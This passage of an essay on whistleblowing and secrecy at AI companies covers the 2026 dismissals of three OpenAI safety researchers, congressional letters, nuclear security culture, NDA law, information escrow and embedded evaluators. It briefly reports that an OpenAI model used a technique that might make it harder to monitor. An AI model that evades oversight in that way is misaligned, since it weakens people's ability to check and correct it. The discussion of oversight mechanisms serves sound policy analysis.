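David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic*. Constantin (2026) summarised the essay on 3 October in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Robinson argued that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", and that this approach no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He wrote that AI companies should learn from nuclear plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster.

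OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It did not announce any change in response to the essay. The same week, it shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but did so because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

Nuclear plants became careful partly because regulators forced them to. At Millstone, the regulator would not let the reactors restart until it was satisfied with how managers treated staff who raised concerns. No AI regulator in the US has that power, so Robinson's comparison also supports creating one that does.

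### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

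A week later the three published a four-page letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave their side of each dismissal. Together with what they wrote on social media, it gives three different stories:

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the person says OpenAI gave | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
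| Balesni | The same investigation, and talks with other companies about keeping AI systems possible to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | She still had access from a recruiting task, opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

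Korbak says that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and without details, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni called the dismissals a pretext. All three denied leaking information for a 1 September article in *The Information* that reported that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that might make it harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques.

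OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Its statement, also quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), referred to a "thorough investigation". OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had each broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

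According to reports later that month, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had investigated the attack with METR. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to him. It adds that the dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executives' meeting room, which may have made the company less forgiving about secrecy.

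Disappearing messages are ambiguous evidence, because both someone leaking secrets and a security-conscious researcher discussing sensitive work would want to use them. They also make the dispute harder to settle, since some messages that could show who is right may no longer exist.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Balesni agrees that he shared material with outsiders but says sensitive details had been removed, and he and OpenAI may disagree about which details were sensitive. Korbak and his colleagues say the company was writing its rules for the investigation as it went. Balesni could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule that a manager thought was clear. To decide between the accounts, an independent investigator would need to see the surviving messages, the policies in force at the time, and how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things.

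Nobody with that power appears to have investigated. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who said that California law protects reports to the government or within the company, but not disclosures to private outside groups, and that he knew of no law that would protect them. He did not judge whether the dismissals were right, because he did not know what the three had shared.

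### Whether the dismissals frightened other staff

Korbak, Wang and Balesni were at least as worried about their former colleagues as about themselves. They wrote that staff had become afraid to speak, and that if normal conduct could suddenly lead to dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Wang noted that they were not the first to leave in suspicious circumstances. In 2024, OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, over alleged leaks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes.

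Their argument about fear does not depend on who is right about the dismissals, because even a justified dismissal can make employees more cautious if they do not know which rule was broken and so cannot be sure they are following it. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the three by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell outside safety organisations, as the three asked.

It is unknown whether staff became more afraid. The three former employees may have heard mostly from sympathetic colleagues, and frightened employees may have been unlikely to tell OpenAI's managers. When the US nuclear regulator suspected a similar problem at the Saint Lucie plant, its inspectors interviewed about 75 people. Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have conducted similar interviews at the company.

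Some of the most prominent critics have a stake in the subject. Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for doing so. Koch founded AIWI, and all three say they help AI whistleblowers speak out. Their dates are correct. Altman endorsed "employee-like access" for evaluators on 12 September, OpenAI signed the White House accord on 29 September, and news of the dismissals came two days later. But a company can, without contradicting itself, give evaluators the access it has approved and punish staff who share more. The timing justifies investigating but is not evidence of a motive.

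Korbak and his colleagues worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but so far it has not. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors that will work inside the company, including Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found, and METR. The assessors can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

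### Questions from Congress

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had been asking AI companies about security since the summer. On 10 August he and dozens of other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. Both companies replied, but he complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had been as open as he had asked.

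On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin reports that they asked 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered this grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on the company's most capable models until independent oversight existed.

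They also complained that OpenAI's reply of 31 August had not mentioned the two employees who warned about monitoring. Casar's colleagues learned of the warning from a newspaper. OpenAI's omission suggests that a company can answer a written question and still leave out the most useful information.

The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which assumed part of the answer to their own question. Korbak and his colleagues say they shared nothing confidential and were doing their jobs. If that is true, OpenAI punished ordinary safety work, which could discourage staff even more than punishing a leak would.

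The deadline for answers was 13 November, but no reply appeared to be public by early December. The signers were in the House minority when they wrote, so they could not force OpenAI to answer.

### Comparing the routes

In April 2025 former OpenAI employees signed an open letter to California's attorney general opposing the company's plan to end its non-profit's control. They called the plan a "palpable threat" to the non-profit's mission (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). About two weeks later OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Others had opposed the plan too, including Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI over it.

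| Route | Case | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to sign, then press coverage | Exit agreements, 2024 | OpenAI released most former staff within a week |
| Internal objection | Monitoring of new models | No known change before the attack |
| Internal objection | Adult mode | OpenAI dismissed the executive, for an unrelated reason by its own account, and later put the feature on hold |
| Joint letter to companies | "Right to Warn", 2024 | Companies met some requests in part |
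| Joint letter to companies | Call for slower development, July 2026 | Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed a slowdown by early October |
| Joint letter to a regulator | OpenAI's non-profit, 2025 | OpenAI kept the non-profit in control |
| Resignation | Leike, Coxon, Robinson | Publicity, reassurances and the loss of an insider |
| Testimony | Saunders, Coxon | Publicity, and in 2025 a bill that has not passed |

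Joint letters have the best record, perhaps partly because each signer is less likely to be punished when many people sign. If a company punished three signers at random to deter others, each of the 13 people who signed in 2024 would face a 23% chance of punishment. Korbak and his colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signers of the July 2026 letter, and each of them would face a chance below 1%. A company would not choose at random, but it could hardly dismiss 394 people. Google faced a similar problem when thousands of its staff protested against Project Maven.

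A letter with a thousand signatures can only include requests that all thousand people support. That makes it better suited to asking for slower development than to reporting that one director skipped a test. An employee who wants to report a skipped test needs a working reporting channel or a regulator who will listen.

How much power the recipient has may matter more than the form of the message. California's attorney general could have challenged OpenAI's new structure in court, so the company had a reason to negotiate. A city council and the minority party in the House had no comparable power, and messages to them have so far led mostly to publicity.

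The comparison is hard to interpret because almost everything in 2026 happened within three months of an attack that had already alarmed the public, regulators and the companies. The July letter might have achieved little a year earlier, before the attack. With so few cases, a different order of events could have led to another route being ranked first.

AI companies have made concessions to staff on procedures more often than on products. They have changed contracts, opened hotlines and given outside evaluators access. Outsiders cannot yet trace the cancellation of any frontier model to an employee's objection, though they probably would not hear about such a case.

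### The cases nobody hears about

Like the studies of famous whistleblowers, these public cases leave out complaints that a company quietly resolved, so they make internal objection look less effective than it is. Suppose that staff at one company raise 100 concerns in a year and managers fix 80 of them, while staff at another raise 20 and managers ignore them all. If a quarter of the people whom managers ignore leave and go public, outsiders see five critics from each company and cannot tell that the first fixes most of the concerns its staff raise.

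GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example of someone speaking out successfully without appearing on any list of AI whistleblowers. OpenAI shelved the launch after the model failed safety tests, but it is not publicly known whether the decision was automatic or somebody had to insist on it.

Failed attempts to raise concerns can also stay hidden, because some people give up after one discouraging conversation and others leave with a settlement that requires silence. The people who become known are also unlikely to be typical of those who see something wrong. Kokotajlo could afford to resist financial pressure worth millions of dollars, but a contractor paid by the hour probably could not.

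## When reporting conflicts with secrecy

Disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 are likely at any company that has secrets to protect and dangers to report. To keep its model weights and research from spies and thieves, a company tells employees only what they need to know and punishes leaks. But whistleblowing depends on employees knowing enough to recognise a problem and being free to tell someone.

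Restricting information can leave nobody with enough of it to see a problem. Suppose an unfinished safety test is dangerous only because the launch is next week. A company of 1,000 people tells 100 of them about the test and 100 about the launch date, choosing each group independently at random, so about ten people know both facts. If it cuts each group to 20, the expected number falls to 0.4, and probably nobody knows both. Real companies do not choose at random, and the manager in charge of the launch usually knows everything but may have the most reason to keep quiet.

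Protecting secrets also depends on people reporting leaks. If an engineer accidentally posts a password online and tells the security team at once, they can cancel it before anyone uses it. If she expects punishment, she may delete the post and hope nobody saw it. The security team then won't know to cancel a password that an intruder may already have.

### Security culture in the nuclear industry

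Nuclear operators face the same conflict, because they guard material that terrorists want and rely on staff to report weaknesses. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the industry adopted the idea of a "safety culture", and from the late 1990s it extended the idea to security. In 2008 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear safety and security, published a guide called *NSS No. 7 Nuclear Security Culture*. It defines nuclear security culture as the characteristics, attitudes and behaviour of people and organisations that support and enhance nuclear security. The guide's model of this culture is based on the beliefs that a credible threat exists and that security is important.

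According to the IAEA guide, a safety culture requires people to share information openly, while a security culture requires them to "restrict communication to authorized persons with a need to know". The IAEA still tells managers to encourage staff to pass on anything that could affect security, so the restriction only limits who can receive a report.

In 2017 the IAEA published *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*, which explains how a plant can measure its culture. A team of staff from different departments surveys and interviews colleagues, reads documents and watches people work. The team compares the results with indicators for 30 characteristics, such as whether managers deal promptly with minor security issues and whether staff find the procedures an excessive burden. It then grades the results red, yellow or green and helps managers write a plan.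 Participation is voluntary and answers are confidential, which the IAEA considers essential for frank replies.

The IAEA expects most nuclear plants to assess themselves, because outsiders would see confidential information, but it warns that staff on the assessment team are likely to be biased. It also accepts that indicators cannot show people's underlying attitudes.

A break-in at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee shows what a poor security culture looks like. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached a building full of weapons-grade uranium. Government investigators found that guards had grown used to false alarms and that a camera covering the area had been broken for months. A few weeks later, an inspector discovered that guards had a copy of a security test, with answers, before they took it. A site can therefore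 do well on a written test even if it can't reliably stop intruders.

The evidence that a better security culture improves conduct is thin, partly because thefts of nuclear material are rare and governments keep the details secret. There is more evidence for safety culture, and ORAU's *Nuclear industry safety culture* cites several studies in which safety performance improved along with it. *The Impact of Cultural Values and Organizational Processes on Nuclear Security Operations* concludes from past incidents that weak organisational processes and values contribute more to security failures than individual mistakes do. That is plausible, but a review of failures cannot show how often plants with the same weaknesses had no such failures.

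Research on ordinary companies gives mixed results. *Individual and Contextual Variables of Cyber Security Behaviour* (2024) found that people behaved more securely in organisations where staff understood their security responsibilities, but less securely in organisations with more positive norms about security. This may be because those organisations assumed that staff already knew enough and stopped training them. An AI company that gets good answers to a culture survey should still test whether staff follow the rules.

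AI companies may also find it hard to build a security culture. For *Nuclear Security Culture in Practice*, Dewey, Foster and colleagues (2021) interviewed more than 20 practitioners at four British nuclear companies. Security commonly lagged behind safety, and people at organisations that had never had a serious incident could see security as a needless expense or an obstacle to their work. AI researchers may be harder to persuade than nuclear engineers, because many come from universities, where people build careers by publishing what they know. Their managers may need persuading too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes deep biases that lead managers of nuclear sites to play down the danger from their own staff.

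### Do people report more when they expect no blame?

TechRadar's *Many workers wouldn't tell their bosses if they'd been hit* reports a survey in which 39% of British office workers said they would not tell their company's security team if they thought they had suffered a cyberattack. They worried most about being blamed and getting into trouble. Cohesity, which ran the survey, sells protection against such attacks and so benefits from alarming results.

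*Predictors of employees' cyber incident reporting intention*, a vignette study, found that people were more willing to report incidents if they felt psychologically safe, meaning they believed they could speak up without being punished or humiliated. The study measured only stated intentions, and people who trust their employer may give more favourable answers to every question.

In *Encouraging Organisational Information Security Incident Reporting*, Ballreich, Volkamer and colleagues (2023) wrote nine versions of a notice that a company could send to its staff, and tested them on 257 people in Germany. In the notice, the company told staff that they had a duty to report incidents, but that it would punish mistakes only in cases of gross negligence or intent. An introduction that stressed legal duties provoked no more negative emotion than a friendly one. Longer examples helped people to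 tell slight negligence from gross negligence, but people who read them still classified only 5.2 of nine cases correctly on average.

That last result matters because someone who can't tell whether her mistake was "gross" can't tell whether the promise covers her. The study also does not show whether the promise works. All nine versions appear to have included it, so the researchers had no comparison group without it. An energy company with about 240 employees sent out the final version, and Ballreich and colleagues collected opinions from 24 of them but did not compare the number of incidents reported before and after. Fifteen of the 24 thought they had to report an incident only if it was serious enough.

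Punishment seems to make people more careful. CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, found in a survey that more than 90% of organisations used sanctions in their security campaigns. In its experiment, people who lost pay for falling for simulated phishing emails became less likely to fall for them, but they also felt more anxious and thought the treatment less fair. A brief training message also reduced mistakes, without these side effects. The main argument against punishment is that people who fear it may hide their mistakes, which the experiment did not measure.

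*Finding Grace in Responses to Adverse Cybersecurity Incidents* (Dupuis, Searle and Renaud, 2024) notes that few studies have tested whether forgiveness works in cybersecurity. The case for blame-free reporting of security mistakes therefore rests mainly on surveys and on evidence from other fields such as aviation. A company could gather better evidence cheaply by promising half its teams that it will not punish honest mistakes reported within a day, then comparing how many mistakes each half reports.

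Even when reporting carries no blame, people need to know what to report and how. In *When technology is not enough* (2025), most staff interviewed at a safety-critical industrial company felt comfortable reporting security incidents, and most knew the button for reporting a phishing email. But most were unsure how to report anything else and had never done so. At an AI company, an engineer might report every suspicious email but not realise that she should also report a colleague's unlogged copy of the model weights.

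### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's team for controlling AI much smarter than people, wrote an internal memo about the company's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or research secrets. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he shared the memo with colleagues and some of the leadership, and then, after a major security incident, with a couple of board members. He said that the company's leaders were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

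OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for an alleged leak. He said he had sent three outside researchers a document of ideas about the safety and security measures that future AI would need, after removing anything sensitive. When he asked what was confidential in it, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the security memo.

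OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that they "did not lead to his separation". It disputed his description of its security. The newspaper revealed that a hacker had stolen details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum in early 2023. OpenAI said it had dealt with that incident and told its board about it before Aschenbrenner joined the company. He described an incident a few weeks after his memo, so the two sides may have been talking about different events.

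In both accounts, he raised security concerns and shared a document outside the company. The accounts contradict each other on whether the memo contributed to his dismissal. The written warning and the records of OpenAI's investigation could help settle this, but neither is public. William Saunders's later testimony that hundreds of employees could have stolen OpenAI's models supports what Aschenbrenner wrote about security, but not his explanation for the dismissal.

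California's SB 53, which did not exist at the time, might protect a similar memo today because it covers reports to people with authority over the employee, which probably includes board members. It would not protect sending a document to outside researchers. Reports about weak security pose a further problem because an accurate description of how someone could steal a model's weights could help a thief. A company has good reason to control where such a memo goes, but not to keep it from the board.

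### Where confidentiality contracts stop

Some whistleblowers break their contracts. In 2018, Christopher Wylie revealed how the company Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles. Katyal describes him as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for violating a non-disclosure agreement. Others don't need to take that risk, because the law limits what these agreements can forbid.

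Since 2011, an SEC rule has forbidden impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule without silencing anybody. In 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had made witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss the investigations without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of nobody this had stopped from reporting. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023, the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up any whistleblower award.

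Whistleblowers described similar terms in a July 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI. According to *The Washington Post*, which obtained their letter, they said that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. That policy may not reassure employees who have signed a contract that contradicts it. Even if the whistleblowers won completely at the SEC, staff would be free to report only possible violations of securities law, such as lying to investors about safety tests.

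The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a US law, provides a broader exception. It shields people from liability under trade secret law when they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It covers contractors as well as employees. An engineer could therefore show California's attorney general an internal test report that contradicts her company's published safety framework.

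The exception does not cover disclosures about dangers that break no law, disclosures to journalists, or getting the material by unlawful means, such as breaking into a computer system. It also may not end a lawsuit quickly. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus claimed immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the case at that stage because it was not yet clear what he meant to do with the documents. An employee is safer if she takes few documents, gives them directly to a lawyer or official, and does not take model weights or code.

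Britain is debating how much further to restrict non-disclosure agreements. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026) summarises a *Guardian* report on a lecture by Wynn-Williams, a former Meta executive who cannot discuss her own memoir because of a severance agreement and an arbitration ruling. Meta says the book contains false claims. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that victims of crime or workplace harassment should be free to speak to anyone, whatever they had signed. Wynn-Williams wants him to ban non-disclosure agreements altogether, including existing ones. She argued that "the people who know are on the inside" of AI companies, while parliament, the press and the law are outside.

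Burnham's proposal, as Bot Mutiny describes it, would do little for an engineer worried about a model, because she is not the victim of a crime or harassment. British law already voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, but a disclosure to the press must meet strict conditions to qualify. A complete ban on confidentiality terms would remove that obstacle, but it would also stop companies from using contracts to protect the details of their security, which nobody outside needs to know. A narrower law could void only the terms that stop staff from reporting serious dangers, and list the people they may tell.

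### Recipients who may see secrets

Under a 1998 US law, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. Everyone who handles the complaint is allowed to see secrets, so employees and contractors can report classified facts without leaking them.

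The weak point in a channel for reporting secret matters is the official who must pass the complaint on. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence, after consulting the Justice Department, did not forward it to Congress within seven days. Congress learned of it because the inspector general wrote to the committees himself. They received the complaint 44 days after the officer filed it, although the legal process was meant to take no more than 21. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

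An AI version would need secure systems for its files, officials who understand safety tests, and a reporting route that no executive can block, leading to someone who can delay a launch. It would also be a tempting target, because one office would hold descriptions of security weaknesses at every leading developer.

### Secure visits to a verifier

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival countries could check that the others are obeying shared rules on AI. Whistleblower programmes are one of its six methods, alongside security features in chips, two kinds of monitoring device, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. It envisages whistleblower reports that are narrow in scope and never become public.

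Such a programme could use secure visits. Every few months, each employee with relevant knowledge would spend an hour alone with a verifier, leaving phones and papers outside. The verifier would ask a fixed list of questions, such as whether the company had trained a model without declaring it. A visit would not reveal who reported something, because everyone attends, and the code and weights would stay where they are, since nobody brings documents.

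Visits cannot stop a researcher from describing a valuable technique from memory, and a verifier from a rival country would be keen to hear it. Visits also fail if everyone involved in a violation stays loyal. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but uncertain in effect because participants may stay loyal. If each participant independently has a 2% chance of revealing a violation, one involving three people has about a 6% chance of being revealed, and one involving 300 is almost certain to be.

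### Information escrow

People may also stay silent because they don't want to be the only accuser. *Information Escrows* (2012), by Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, proposes letting people leave an allegation with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only if someone else makes an allegation about the same person. Psst.org, a non-profit for technology workers, offers a similar service. Workers can put information in an encrypted digital safe and wait to see whether others share their concern.

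The engineer in the first section stayed silent because her reasons for reporting came to 15, less than her expected loss of 24. A second witness might raise the chance of action from 20% to 30% and lower the chance of retaliation from 40% to 30%. Her reasons would then come to 20, more than her expected loss of 18, so she would report. If no second witness appears, nobody sees her allegation and she risks very little.

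Escrow works badly when few people know about a problem. Suppose each of them has a 5% chance of reporting alone but a 20% chance of using escrow, and that they decide independently:

| People who know | Chance that anyone reports alone | Chance that at least two use escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% |
| 6 | 26% | 34% |
| 20 | 64% | 93% |

The percentages in the example are invented, but under any such assumptions, tight restrictions on information within a company make escrow less useful. Escrow could do harm if someone who would have reported alone deposits her warning and waits for a match while the launch goes ahead. She could avoid this by setting a date after which the intermediary asks her whether to send it anyway.

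The intermediary does not pass on unmatched allegations, which limits leaks, but it still has to store them safely. Staff can reduce the risk of a leak by describing the problem without attaching documents. Even then, they may be breaking their contracts, and SB 53 does not list private intermediaries as recipients.

### Evaluators inside the company

A company can bring the recipient in instead of sending information out. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The next month OpenAI admitted four assessors, each with an agreed scope.

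This arrangement removes much of the need to copy documents. An engineer who doubts a test result can tell an evaluator which log to read, so the log stays inside the company. The evaluator can also check whether the engineer has misunderstood the log, which a journalist usually cannot do.

METR's early work at Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of this access. In November it estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Outsiders therefore learned of a flaw in an official document without a leak. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers had to trust METR's judgement about much of the evidence.

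Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the bank cannot send them away, whereas AI evaluators work at the company's invitation and may hesitate to publish something that could end their access. Even examiners with legal powers can become too close to the people they watch. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs, who said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. She had secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues sounded reluctant to confront Goldman. The New York Fed rejected her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

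Staff also need to know what they may tell an evaluator, as Korbak's dispute with OpenAI shows. In California, an engineer who tells an evaluator too much could lose her job with no legal remedy. Companies could fix this by promising in writing that staff may tell embedded evaluators anything relevant to safety, and by making the evaluators responsible for keeping it secret. Legislators could go further and add approved evaluators to the list of people staff can safely report to.
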